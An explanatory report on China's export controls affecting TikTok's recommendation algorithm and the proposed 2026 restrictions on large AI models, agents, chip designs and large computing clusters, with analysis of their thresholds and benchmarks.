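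Congress passed a law in April 2024 that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business by 19 January 2025 or lose access to American app stores. ChinaFile's *Tick Tock for TikTok* (2024), a discussion among experts, considered whether the company could defeat the law on free-speech grounds or avoid it some other way. The law was stricter than Trump's orders in ruling out any continuing cooperation with ByteDance over the operation of a recommendation algorithm. A buyer would therefore need its own copy of the algorithm or a replacement, and the Chinese government could refuse to license the copy.

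TikTok used this conflict in court, stating in its May 2024 petition that the Chinese government had made clear it would not permit the sale of the recommendation engine. Making a sale look impossible helped the company's case against the law, but MOFCOM's statement of the previous year also supported this claim. One group of bidders, led by the American businessman Frank McCourt, offered to buy the app without its algorithm.

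The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025. Trump returned to office three days later and postponed enforcement several times while his administration looked for a deal. An agreement seemed close in April 2025, until Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods. Trump said that China had changed its position because of the tariffs, and ByteDance said that any agreement would be subject to approval under Chinese law.

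American and Chinese negotiators reached a framework on TikTok in Madrid on 15 September 2025. Wang Jingtao, deputy head of China's internet regulator, said its main elements were entrusting a partner with handling American users' data and content security, and licensing the use of the algorithm and other intellectual property. The Chinese side said it would review the technology exports and the licensing according to law. Trump's order of 25 September approved the plan on the American side and required recommendation models that use American users' data to be retrained under the supervision of American security partners.

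The parties signed the deal in December 2025, as NewsRadio 910 WLTP's *TikTok Signs Deal To Launch New US Joint Venture* (2025) reported, and completed it on 22 January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX each took 15 per cent of the joint venture. ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent, just under the law's 20 per cent limit, and other investors hold the rest.

| Question | Outcome for the algorithm |
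|---|---|
| Who owns the underlying technology? | ByteDance, which licenses its use |
| Who trains the American version? | The joint venture, on American users' data |
| Where does that version run? | In Oracle's cloud in the United States |
| Did China have to approve? | Yes, because a licence to use technology abroad is also an export |

Each government could say this arrangement met its demands. China had not allowed ByteDance to sell the algorithm, and the United States had an algorithm that an American-controlled company trained and Oracle guarded. It is debatable whether a continuing licence amounts to the cooperation that the 2024 law forbids, and some members of Congress raised the question. Techdirt's *TikTok Deal Done And It's Somehow The Shittiest Possible Outcome* (2025) reported that the Chinese government had approved the deal, and argued that the new ownership worsened the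 main problems people had complained about with TikTok.

The settlement covers only the United States. In August 2026 the American government lifted its ban on TikTok on federal devices. Experts quoted in China Daily's *TikTok reversal exposes limits of security claims* (2026) took this as evidence that the earlier restrictions had depended largely on ownership and geopolitics. In November, Germany and Austria called for European owners to take over TikTok's EU business because the Chinese state might have access to data, according to Constantin's *Germany, Austria want TikTok under EU ownership* (2026). TikTok said the plan had no merit. If ByteDance sold that business with the recommendation technology, it would again need a Chinese licence.

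### An overdue update or a veto for one deal

When asked on 3 September 2020 whether the revision was meant to delay the sale of TikTok, MOFCOM spokesperson Gao Feng said it did not target any specific firm, according to CGTN's *China: Revised list of banned tech export items does not target any specific firm* (2020). Zhong reported that MOFCOM called the revision a routine adjustment of the 2008 catalogue.

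The ministries had published a draft in July 2018, two years before Trump's orders, and most of the 53 changes, such as the one on cashmere goat breeding, had nothing to do with ByteDance. Even among the five AI control points, those on speech and exam marking fit iFlytek, a Chinese speech recognition and educational software company, much better than TikTok.

The timing suggests the opposite. The ministries left the draft unadopted for two years, then published the final text 14 days after Trump ordered the sale. State media linked it to ByteDance within a day. China Briefing's *Why is China Introducing New Export Controls?* also remarked on the timing, and described some of the newly restricted technologies as personalised products that had become sensitive because of geopolitics or foreign governments' scrutiny.

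The entry codes date the wholly new entries to about 2018, but they cannot be used to date the AI control points, which sit under an older code. The control point on personalised push is the only one of the five without examples. This is weak evidence that it was added late, because officials may have thought the name clear enough.

The 2023 revision is stronger evidence that the ministries had TikTok in mind. They narrowed the other AI control points and gave machine translation a minimum score. Shops, news sites and music services around the world were already using recommendation systems, so there was a strong case for giving those a threshold too. The ministries instead kept the control point that mattered most to TikTok and described it more fully, nine months after MOFCOM had said that a sale would need approval. A threshold would also have protected a field in which Chinese companies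 excel, if that was their aim.

The revision as a whole was probably a real and long-overdue update, but the dispute over TikTok probably explains its timing and why the entry on personalised push has stayed so broad. The restriction applies to every Chinese exporter and has outlasted the American settlement, so calling it "a veto written for one deal" goes too far. ByteDance's legal position was the same under either interpretation.

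### How the restriction worked without a refusal

China never published a decision refusing to let ByteDance sell TikTok's algorithm, and it did not need to, because the contract would have had no effect without an export licence. A buyer who agreed a price in September 2020 therefore could not be sure of receiving the main thing it was paying for. ByteDance responded by taking the algorithm out of the deal. In 2025 the parties put it back in, but as a licence to use technology that ByteDance would still own.

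The restricted class suited this purpose better than the prohibited class would have. A prohibition would have left the Chinese government with nothing to offer in negotiations. The restriction allowed it to delay its decision for five years and settle the matter as part of wider trade talks. The licensing criteria are broad enough to justify either granting or refusing a licence.

The case does not show how much the restriction achieved by itself. American court rulings and a change of president also helped stop the sale planned in 2020, and tariffs helped stop the one planned in April 2025. The strongest evidence that the restriction had an effect is the form of the deals. ByteDance excluded the algorithm within a month of the revision, and the final agreement licensed it on terms that Chinese officials had announced beforehand. However, ByteDance also had commercial reasons to keep its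 most valuable technology, and might have sought similar terms without pressure from Beijing.

The Chinese government does sometimes state its position publicly. *跑不了了，中国"AI禁令"震动全球* (荣, 2026) recounts that in April 2026 it published a decision prohibiting Meta's purchase of Manus, a developer of AI agents. The government made that decision under its security review of foreign investment, not under the catalogue. For a company planning to sell restricted technology, the practical lesson of TikTok is that the lack of a refusal does not indicate consent, and that the parties should settle early which technology the buyer needs.

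### The current text and the 2026 draft

The restriction on personalised push is now control point 18 of entry 086501X, the old information processing entry under a new code. CSET's translation of the July 2025 catalogue has the same wording as the 2023 text. It refers to systems that companies train and improve continuously with "massive data". This might exclude a very small system, but the text gives no figure for "massive". Its list of components ends with "and so on".

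MOFCOM's Announcement No. 48 describes the 2026 revision as an addition of technologies and does not mention amending or removing any existing entry. One of the four groups of proposed AI technologies has the same name as the old entry, "information processing", but the new entries would have their own codes. The proposed entry on agents, for instance, is 266505X, according to 荣. The 65 stands for software and information technology services, the same industry as the recommendation entry.

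An exporter of recommendation technology therefore needs a full licence today, whatever happens to the draft, and cannot use interim registration instead. The draft offers automatic licensing for some exports and excludes AI technology that is already public, but the announcement applies these concessions to the proposed technologies, not to the older entry. If the ministries adopt the additions with the technical indicators that MOFCOM's spokesperson described, developers will be able to check many advanced AI systems against a numerical threshold, but there will still be no threshold for recommendation systems, even simple ones.

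## The proposed entries for AI models and agents

Most of the proposed entries for large models and agents set numerical thresholds, unlike the AI control points of 2020. A few depend on the training data or the intended use. The entries are still proposals, so a company that transfers such a technology abroad today has to register the transfer but doesn't need a licence.

The table uses the four fields in MOFCOM's announcement. None of them is specific to chips or cyber tools, so the table lists those under clusters and information processing. The codes come from Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which explains the annex item by item. The other details come from 荣, Global Times and MOFCOM's spokesperson.

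| Field | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on China's "core data" (266501J) | Models trained on "important data"; core technologies of the largest and best models (266504X) |
| Agents | High-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Agent technologies that reach set benchmarks (266505X) |
| Computing clusters, with chips | None | Design of advanced AI and memory chips (266506X); technology for clusters of over 10,000 accelerator cards (266507X) |
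| Information processing, with cyber tools | AI that generates and mutates malicious code | AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities; voiceprint recognition; other information processing |

The spokesperson counted 14 prohibited and 26 restricted technologies among the 40 but gave no separate count for AI. The full interview, in Securities Times' *《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟修订，增列三大领域40项技术*, mentions prohibitions outside AI on perovskite solar modules, platforms for cell and gene therapy, and technology for handling pathogens. AI can therefore account for at most 11 of the 14 prohibitions, and the table shows at least 3. This means that most of the 23 AI technologies, between 12 and 20, are restricted.

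The ministries seem to be counting technologies rather than catalogue entries. Code 266505X alone covers planning, teamwork between agents, tool use and game-like decisions. If the final text keeps this grouping, the catalogue will grow by fewer than 40 entries.

### Models trained on core or important data

Two of the proposed entries cover models based on their training data, regardless of capability. Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) quotes the prohibited entry as covering large models that provide a service after training on China's core data. According to 荣, the restricted entry uses the same wording for important data.

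The terms "core data" and "important data" come from the Data Security Law of 2021. Article 21 grades data by their importance to the economy and society, and by the harm that would follow if someone altered, destroyed, leaked or misused them. Core data are those that concern national security, the lifelines of the national economy, important aspects of people's livelihood or major public interests. The law does not define important data, but leaves regions and government departments to draw up catalogues of them for their own fields.

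The State Council's regulations on network data security, in force since January 2025, give a general definition of important data. Such data relate to particular fields, groups or regions, or reach a certain precision or scale, and leaking or misusing them could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability, or public health and safety.

Data that many companies handle every day can count as important. Under China's 2021 rules on car data, for example, important data includes any street video that shows faces or number plates, and personal information about more than 100,000 people. A carmaker that trained a large model for assisted driving on such video might need a licence to give the model to a foreign partner, even if the model was far smaller than those behind leading chatbots.

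A developer may not know that its data count as important data. Under China's 2024 rules on cross-border data flows, a company has to submit data for a security assessment as important data only if the authorities have notified the company or announced publicly that the data are classified that way. MOFCOM could give developers a workable test by applying the same principle to the catalogue. Otherwise, a developer would have to judge every source in its training data against a definition based on possible harm.

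The draft makes an exception for traces of important data, up to 0.1 per cent. This is a generous allowance for a large model. Developers measure training text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and the largest models are trained on tens of trillions of them. If the percentage refers to tokens, a model trained on 30 trillion could include 30 billion tokens of important data, about as much text as 300,000 novels.

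The allowance is harder to apply to a model that a company adapts for one industry. Suppose a hospital supplier takes an existing model and trains it further on 1 billion tokens of medical text. If only the new text counts, no more than 1 million of those tokens may be important data. If the original training data counts too, all 1 billion could be important data and still make up less than 0.1 per cent of the total.

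China probably proposed these entries because a model can carry data out of the country. China already requires a security assessment before a company sends important data abroad. A trained model can sometimes reproduce passages of its training text, so a foreign recipient of the weights might recover some of the data that the rules were meant to keep in China.

That would explain why the prohibited entry sets no minimum size or ability. It would ban the export of a 7-billion-parameter model that a grid operator had trained on core data, while a model hundreds of times larger, trained on public web pages, would only need a licence. Zhao Qiuyan, a researcher at an industry portal, told Global Times that "core large models" are prohibited and "important large models" restricted, which is right only if "core" and "important" describe the data. China's best-known chatbots are core models in the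 everyday sense, but the prohibition would not cover them unless their developers used core data.

Read literally, the reference to providing a service also excludes a model that an institute trains on core data for its own research and never offers to anyone. Global Times' English summary doesn't include this condition and describes the prohibition as covering the core technologies of models trained on sensitive national data. A research model would be as likely as a commercial one to reveal its training data, so the ministries could specify in the final text whether the prohibition covers research models.

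### Three tests for the largest and best models

A model trained entirely on public data can still be restricted if it is large or good enough. The entry covers a model's core technologies: its weights, its checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), its source code, its architecture, and the methods of training and running it. According to 荣, meeting any one of three tests is enough:

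- training compute of at least 10²⁶ FLOP
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a capability at the "world-leading level", meaning a place in the global top ten.

The compute test uses a figure that American rules had used earlier. It equals 100 trillion trillion operations. Developers seldom publish their training compute, but outsiders can estimate it with a common rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

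The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

Only the active parameters count in this formula. Most of the largest Chinese models use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides the model into many blocks and sends each token through only a few of them. A model with 2 trillion parameters may use only 50 billion for any one token, so its training compute is the same as that of a 50-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for every token.

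Training a model with 50 billion active parameters takes about 300 billion operations per token, so 10²⁶ operations would cover about 333 trillion tokens. The table shows the same calculation for other active parameter counts.

| Active parameters | Training tokens needed to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 50 billion | 333 trillion |
| 100 billion | 167 trillion |
| 200 billion | 83 trillion |
| 500 billion | 33 trillion |
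| 2 trillion | 8.3 trillion |

In 2025, Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, about a ninth of what the first row requires. DeepSeek-V3, released in 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same formula, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a thirtieth of the threshold. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) that no Chinese model released so far reaches the compute threshold.

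The parameter test is much easier to meet because it appears to count every parameter, active or not. A developer can reach 2 trillion parameters by adding experts to a mixture-of-experts model while still routing each token through only a few, which takes more memory but hardly any more arithmetic per token. The parameter test is also the one in the summary line of Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026).

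For now, the parameter and ranking tests determine which Chinese models are restricted. The compute test could still matter for a model built differently. A model with 1 trillion parameters, all active, would be well under the parameter limit but reach 10²⁶ FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens, an ordinary amount of text. The compute test could also start to matter if Chinese developers obtained many more chips.

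The rule of thumb for counting compute covers only the initial training on text. Developers now use a growing share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, and much of that power goes into generating the attempts. A developer could also leave out abandoned runs, or the computing done by a larger model that wrote some of the training text. Two engineers could therefore reach quite different totals for the same model. The differences hardly matter now because Chinese models are so far below the threshold, but they will matter for the first model that comes close.

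Parameters are easier to count exactly, but a company can design a model to stay below the limit. A model with 1.9 trillion parameters would fall under the 2 trillion limit and probably perform about as well as one that reached it. The ranking test makes this workaround less useful, since a model that performs among the world's ten best is restricted at any size.

### Which Chinese models the tests would catch

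荣 applied the tests to four well-known models. This classification is a journalist's reading, not an official one. MOFCOM has not named any models, and Token Runner said it could not confirm which companies' models the list would cover.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Test met | Position if the draft is adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | Over 2 trillion | Parameters | Open version outside the controls |
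| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | Over 2 trillion | Parameters | Open version outside the controls |
| ERNIE 5.0 | Baidu | Over 2 trillion | Parameters | Licence needed |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | Global top ten | Open version outside the controls |

The figure for ERNIE 5.0 matches Baidu's own. When Baidu presented the model in November 2025, it said the model had 2.4 trillion parameters in total, with fewer than 3 per cent active at a time. With at most 72 billion active parameters, ERNIE 5.0 would have needed at least 231 trillion training tokens to meet the compute test, so it is restricted only because of its total size.

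Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is also the only one of the four models that is entirely closed, according to 荣. The draft excludes technology that is already public, so the controls would not cover the published versions of the other three. DeepSeek, for instance, has put the full weights of V4-Pro on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, under a licence that allows almost any use.

荣 concludes that the new rules will not really restrict these open models. This is true of the published weights, but probably not of everything else the entry covers. A developer that releases weights often keeps its training code, intermediate checkpoints and many of its methods private. If Moonshot sold a foreign company the unpublished training code for Kimi K3, that code would be a core technology of a model above 2 trillion parameters, and Moonshot could hardly argue that it was already public. The same would apply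 to an improved version of Qwen3.8-Max that Alibaba had not released.

Token Runner reports that the developer MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered the open release and overseas licensing of some of its models under Announcement No. 48. According to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster had already named DeepSeek and MiniMax as having completed registration.

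Interim registration applies only to technologies on the draft list, so the two companies must have thought that some of their models met one of the tests, or might meet one. DeepSeek's V4-Pro is below the parameter limit, so the ranking test is the most likely reason for its registration, unless the company registered a larger model that it had not yet released. Both companies may also have registered as a precaution, since registration is much less burdensome than a licence.

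Another difficulty is that the entry covers technologies but the tests measure models, and one training method may be used for many models. Suppose a company uses the same method for a model with 3 trillion parameters and one with 30 billion, and wants to license it to a foreign laboratory that will build only small models. The method contributed to a restricted model, but the laboratory could not build anything comparable without far more computing power. The company would have to decide whether the method is restricted because it was used to train the large model, or only when it is exported with that model. The safer assumption is that it is restricted, because the entry names training methods separately from weights.

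### A ranking that changes every month

The ranking test is the most unusual of the three. Token Runner quotes a note in the annex that defines the world-leading level as the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. This definition sets the cutoff and when it applies, but doesn't specify which ranking to use.

The many public evaluations of AI models produce different rankings. In some, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Others average the scores from a set of examinations, or test only programming or mathematics. A model might be sixth for programming, fifteenth for general knowledge and thirtieth in the votes. Many Chinese models could be restricted if one top-ten place is enough, including small ones with a single speciality, but there may be only a few if the exporter has to consider a model's results overall.

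A model's rank also depends on how the ranking counts entries. Some rankings list the same model several times, once for each setting of how long it reasons. If three American companies each have a model listed at three settings at the top, a Chinese model could be the fourth-best in the world and still be listed tenth. One more setting listed above it would move it to eleventh and out of the restricted class, even though the Chinese model itself had not changed.

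The same thing happens when competitors release better models. A model in ninth place loses its restricted status if two foreign companies publish stronger ones. The test therefore measures how far a technology is ahead of others, and is a poor measure of how dangerous it is, because a model that can help with a cyberattack can still do so after falling to eleventh place.

However, a ranking has an advantage for protecting a commercial lead. Models drop out of the top ten as the field advances, so the test never needs the kind of revision that the outdated supercomputer threshold needed in 2023. Older models could therefore become free to export within months. The fixed limits on compute and parameters will still become outdated. A model with 2 trillion parameters will remain restricted until the ministries amend the entry, even after models of that size become ordinary.

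The moving threshold makes it hard for exporters to plan contracts. Any preliminary approval must come before substantive negotiations, but under the annex, whether a model needs approval depends on its ranking at the time of export. A company might begin negotiating over a model ranked fourteenth, which needs no approval. If an update moves the model up to eighth before delivery, the company will have negotiated without an approval that it turns out to need. Conversely, a company might apply for a licence for a model ranked eighth and find, after a review of a month or more, that the model has fallen to twelfth and no longer needs one.

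If a contract includes regular updates and each update counts as a new export, as might have happened with TikTok, the exporter would have to check the ranking each time before delivering it.

Unreleased models are a larger gap. A model that its developer has never made available is not ranked in any public evaluation, so the ranking test, read literally, would not apply to it. A company could transfer the weights of its best internal model to a foreign buyer, and the other two tests would apply only if the model was very large. Leading developers often have their best systems for months before the public can use them, and a buyer would value the weights most during that time.

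The ministries could deal with most of these problems by naming the evaluations, saying how to count different versions of a model, and making the date of the licence application the relevant date. They could also treat an unreleased model as restricted if its developer's own tests placed it in the top ten. The announcement invited comments on the indicators.

### The benchmarks for agents

An agent usually consists of a large model and software that gives the model tools, tracks its progress and determines when to prompt it for the next step. Two companies can build very different agents on the same model. The software may therefore be the valuable part even when the model is open to everyone, which is a reason to list agent technology separately.

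Rong also connects the new entries with Manus, the agent developer whose sale to Meta the Chinese government blocked. Manus moved its headquarters and main staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, months before Meta offered $2 billion to $2.5 billion for it, and said in August 2026 that it was independent again. The catalogue had no specific entry for agents during this period.

The table gives the benchmarks in 荣's account of code 266505X.

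| Ability | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Planning | Splits a task into a chain of at least 20 subtasks, with at least 80% accuracy; at least 90% of subtasks succeed |
| Multi-agent work | At least 60 agents work together at once; they take no more than twice as long as a single agent; at least 85% consistency |
| Tool use | Can use at least 200 third-party tools; picks the right one at least 90% of the time; at least 90% success when combining three or more |
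| Game-like decisions | Decisions at least 20 steps deep, or at least 10 agents at once; responds within 200 milliseconds and controls at least 10 units; beats over 90% of humans on a standard game benchmark |

An agent technology is restricted if it meets the benchmarks for any one of planning, multi-agent work or tool use. The figures within each of these rows seem to apply together, so a system that could use 500 tools but often picked the wrong one would not meet the tool-use benchmarks. The fourth row is a separate category, and 荣 says explicitly that a system must meet all of that row's conditions.

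An agent can meet the planning benchmark and still fail most of its tasks. If it completes each of 20 subtasks 90 per cent of the time, and one failure ruins the whole task, it finishes only about 12 per cent of tasks (0.9²⁰). To finish half, it would need a success rate of almost 97 per cent on each subtask. Real agents can notice a mistake and try again, so this calculation is a worst case. Twenty steps is a modest length for the agents of 2026, and several commercial products probably meet the benchmark on routine work.

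For tool use, by contrast, the success rate on combined tasks decides most cases. An agent that picks the right tool 90 per cent of the time will make three correct choices in a row only about 73 per cent of the time. To succeed at 90 per cent of tasks that combine three tools, it has to choose correctly almost 97 per cent of the time or recover well from its errors. The number of tools matters less, because a developer can connect another tool in minutes, or disconnect one to bring the total below 200.

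The meaning of the multi-agent benchmark depends on what the 60 agents are doing. If they split a job 60 times as large as the single agent's, finishing within twice the time means doing at least 30 times as much work per hour, which takes considerable coordination. If they do the same job as the single agent, the team could take longer than one agent and still qualify. The first interpretation makes more sense as a sign of advanced technology. "Consistency" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the agents agree with one another or that the team reaches the same result as the single agent.

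The 200-millisecond limit in the fourth row excludes most agents that write software or book travel, because large language models usually take longer than that to work through a complicated decision. The row fits programs that direct many moving units at once, such as armies in a strategy game or a swarm of drones. 荣 places this category among technologies with both military and civilian uses, and thinks it could also cover the systems that NetEase, Tencent and the start-up 启元世界 developed to play *Honor of Kings* and *StarCraft II*. The restriction would apply to the engine that makes the decisions, so the companies could still sell their games abroad.

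Beating 90 per cent of humans is not a high standard for such systems. In 2019 AlphaStar, a program from the British laboratory DeepMind, was rated above 99.8 per cent of ranked *StarCraft II* players. Whether a system meets the standard also depends on which humans the exporter counts. Ranked players are much better than the general public, and professionals are better still, so a program could beat 90 per cent of casual players and lose to every professional.

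For ordinary agents, 荣 expects the benchmarks to matter mainly to a few large developers, and names Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. These companies might need a licence for their productivity agents if they transferred the technology abroad or installed it there for a customer.

### Agents for infrastructure, defence and government

The draft prohibits exports of an agent only if it is specially or mainly for highly sensitive uses and meets the performance benchmarks for restricted agents in code 266505X. Highly sensitive uses include critical information infrastructure, the defence industry and core government work. Wallstreetcn and 荣 both give the wording.

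In Chinese cybersecurity law, critical information infrastructure means important networks and systems in fields such as energy, transport, water, finance and public communications, where damage or a leak could seriously harm national security or the public interest. The authorities responsible for each field decide which systems qualify and notify the operators. A developer can therefore ask its customer whether a system qualifies, which is easier than judging how sensitive the system is.

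The use often decides the class. Consider an agent that can plan 20 steps ahead with the required accuracy:

| Version of the agent | Class under the draft |
|---|---|
| A general office assistant, which a power company also happens to use | Restricted |
| A version built to balance supply and demand on the national grid | Prohibited |
| A version built for the grid that fails all the benchmarks | Neither, under these entries |

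The weak agent in the last row could still reveal how the grid works, but other rules would probably stop its export, including those on state secrets and the proposed prohibition on models trained on core data.

The word "mainly" will be harder to apply. Many companies build one general agent and adapt it for each customer. A developer that earns most of its income from government ministries might sell almost the same software to a foreign retailer. Officials could call the agent mainly governmental and prohibit the sale if they looked at the product's history, but would only restrict it if they looked at the export version. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping the general agent separate from the parts it wrote for sensitive customers, and by recording which customers use each.

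The list of sensitive uses also ends with the Chinese equivalent of "etc.", as the control points on speech and exam marking did in 2020. Officials could add other uses of similar sensitivity without amending the text.

### How to measure an agent

The precision of the agent benchmarks depends on the tests behind them. A planning accuracy of 80 per cent has no definite meaning until someone has chosen the tasks and decided what counts as a correct plan. A plan for a trip, for example, can start with the flights or the hotel, and a test that accepted only one order would mark many good plans as wrong. The same agent might split simple office tasks correctly 95 per cent of the time and unfamiliar scientific ones 50 per cent of the time.

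China was still developing common standards for such tests when the ministries drafted the entries. In November 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association published a draft standard for evaluating agents, *智能体评测指标与方法* (2025). According to the drafters' notes, the lack of evaluation norms had led to disorder in the industry and products of uneven quality. The drafters, who included a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, planned to combine objective measurements with users' judgements.

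A second draft from the same association, *人工智能 智能体能力分级与评测方法* (2026), sets out levels of ability for agents. According to its notes, testing an agent differs from testing a large model because the tester must use real business situations and check whether the agent reaches the business goal by permitted steps. This approach is sensible for helping a buyer choose a product but less suitable for an export threshold, because a bank and a factory would test the same agent on different work and get different results. Both drafts were written before Announcement No. 48, and as association standards they do not bind MOFCOM.

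Chance also matters when an agent's success rate is close to a threshold. If the true rate is 90 per cent and a tester gives the agent 100 tasks, the result will usually be between 84 and 96 per cent. With 1,000 tasks, the range narrows to roughly 88 to 92 per cent. A company that ran the smaller test several times could easily get one result below 90 per cent and present that one to officials.

Export controls give a developer a reason to make its agent score lower. Developers normally choose tasks and settings that show their agents at their best, but one that wants to avoid needing a licence can lower the score by choosing harder tasks, allowing fewer attempts or connecting an older model. Since companies classify their own technology, the first measurement will come from the company with the strongest interest in the result.

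MOFCOM could limit this by publishing a fixed set of tasks, specifying the tools and number of attempts allowed, and naming laboratories to run the tests. Developers would train their agents on similar tasks, as they do with well-known benchmarks, so the ministry would have to replace the tasks regularly. A simpler method would be to use companies' own advertising as evidence. If a developer advertised that its agent handles 300 tools with 95 per cent accuracy, it would find it difficult to convince the ministry that the figure is below 90.

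Until the ministries settle on a method, a company with a capable agent has good reason to register if it is unsure whether it must. Such uncertainty would be a much greater burden under the final entries, which would require a licence.

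## The proposed entries for chips, computing clusters and cyber tools

The other AI entries concern chips, the computing clusters that train large models, and a few kinds of software, mainly for attacking or defending computer systems. Of the 17 entries outside AI, 5 cover work with pathogens, cell and gene therapy, and small nucleic acid drugs, and 12 cover the manufacture of polysilicon, silicon wafers and solar cells.

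### Chip design

Entry 266506X covers design technology for processors, flash memory and working memory (DRAM) chips, according to 荣. Processors do the calculations. Flash memory keeps files in phones and solid-state drives even when the power is off, while DRAM holds the data a processor is using and loses it without power.

Some news reports left it unclear whether these technologies would be banned. Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, began by saying that China planned to restrict or ban 40 technologies in fields that included chips. The annex shows that these technologies would be restricted, since the entry's code ends in X, and Token Runner also lists the entry as restricted.

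荣 gives four conditions that mark a design as advanced:

- a manufacturing process of 14 nanometres or finer
- the ability to do floating-point arithmetic
- advanced packaging
- bonding.

A process is a factory's method of making transistors, the tiny switches in a chip. The number in its name once measured part of the transistor but now mostly labels a generation, with lower numbers meaning smaller transistors. The Taiwanese contract chipmaker TSMC calls its version of this generation 16 nanometres, while China's SMIC calls its own 14. Read literally, the draft would restrict a design for SMIC's process but might not restrict a comparable design for TSMC's.

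Floating-point arithmetic stores a number as digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation, so a chip can handle very large and very small values. Training an AI model requires this range because many corrections to the model's weights are tiny. Nearly all phone and computer processors support floating-point arithmetic, so the condition excludes little besides simple controllers and some chips that run trained models using only whole numbers.

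Advanced packaging joins several chips so closely that they work almost as one. In a 2.5D package the chips lie side by side on a base with very fine wiring, and in a 3D package they are stacked. Hybrid bonding stacks chips by pressing their copper contacts directly together without solder, which leaves room for many more connections.

How much the entry covers depends on whether a design must meet several of these conditions or only one. *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (郑, 2026) notes that factories have mass-produced 16- and 14-nanometre chips for more than ten years, and that these chips are common in smartphones, cars and optical communications. If meeting the process and floating-point conditions were enough, the entry would cover the design of an ordinary phone processor. However, Global Times describes the restricted processors as 2.5D and 3D AI chips, which suggests that a processor design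 must also use advanced packaging. This narrower reading fits MOFCOM's statement that the scope is limited. 荣 reads the entry more broadly and calls the threshold low. The companies 荣 names as affected include Cambricon, Huawei's HiSilicon, the memory maker CXMT and Horizon Robotics, which designs chips for cars.

The 14-nanometre condition is far behind the world's best chips and behind China's best, but the packaging and bonding conditions are much closer to the leading edge. Huawei's Kirin 2026 phone processor uses 3D stacking and hybrid bonding, according to TechNews' *不靠 EUV 也能獨自升級！華為公開新論文* (2026). DIGITIMES's *先進製程受阻改攻封裝 華為混合鍵合HBM論文引南韓警惕* (2026) reported that Huawei has also used hybrid bonding to develop high-bandwidth memory, the stacked working memory that sits beside an AI processor. American export controls keep Huawei from getting the equipment for the finest processes, so it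 has a strong reason to improve its chips through packaging.

Foreign demand for Chinese know-how is clearest in flash memory. YMTC, China's leading flash maker, makes the memory cells on one silicon wafer and the control circuits on another, then bonds the two together. Downing (2026) points out in *China’s draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix’s reported patent licensing* that the draft would require a licence to export the bonding technology used in 3D flash. That could affect reported deals in which YMTC licenses its patents to Samsung and SK hynix.

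The draft excludes technology that is already public, but it is unclear whether that exclusion covers patents. A patent publishes the invention, so YMTC could argue that its patents are outside the controls. But the State Council's Regulations count a patent licence as a technology export, and the Korean companies would be paying for permission to use the invention. The final text could settle this by specifying whether a published patent counts as public technology.

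### Why a design needs a licence and a chip does not

The list does not cover finished chips or solid-state drives. Cambricon could therefore sell 10,000 AI processors to a data centre in Malaysia without a licence under this entry, but might need one to give a Malaysian partner the circuit layout of a single model. A foreign company that buys a processor can use or resell it, but to copy it the company would have to work out the arrangement of billions of transistors. With the design files, its engineers could alter the chip and order more from a factory. 荣 thinks the entry's main purpose is to stop foreign companies from using joint ventures to obtain Chinese designs.

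The distinction is harder to apply to manufacturing. Most Chinese chip companies have no factories, as 郑 explains, and send their designs to TSMC, Samsung or a factory in mainland China. A company that sends a restricted design to Taiwan is moving the know-how itself out of the mainland. The draft offers automatic licensing for chip manufacture abroad, which implies the ministries consider such a transfer an export.

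The United States has also restricted this trade. Until 19 November 2026, an overseas factory could make a commercial chip of 16 nanometres or finer for a Chinese designer without an American licence if the factory or an approved packaging company certified that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. A new American rule ended that arrangement. According to market reports that 郑 cites, TSMC has suspended such orders unless the customer has an American licence. If the ministries adopt the draft, a Chinese designer may need approval from Beijing to send the design abroad and from Washington to have the chip made.

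### Computing clusters

Entry 266507X restricts technology for clusters of more than 10,000 accelerator cards, the circuit boards that carry AI processors. Training divides the work on one model among all the cards, which have to combine their results at every step. A delay at one card can therefore hold up thousands of others. The four listed technologies each reduce this waiting.

High-speed links carry the results between cards. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 of its processors entirely by optical links, with 14 optical transceivers for each processor. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, found that the system used 2.6 times as much power as its Nvidia rival for the same amount of computing, but was more advanced by some measures because of its networking, optics and software. Good links can thus make up for weaker chips, though the system then uses more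 electricity.

Fault tolerance keeps a training run going when equipment fails. Training a large model takes weeks or months, and if each card fails once in five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 cards will have a failure about every 4.4 hours. The software therefore saves checkpoints regularly, detects the faulty card, replaces it with a spare and resumes from the last checkpoint. Engineers who built a cluster of 18,432 Chinese-made cards halved the recovery time, according to *Cloud-based intelligent computing center ten-thousand card cluster innovation and practice*.

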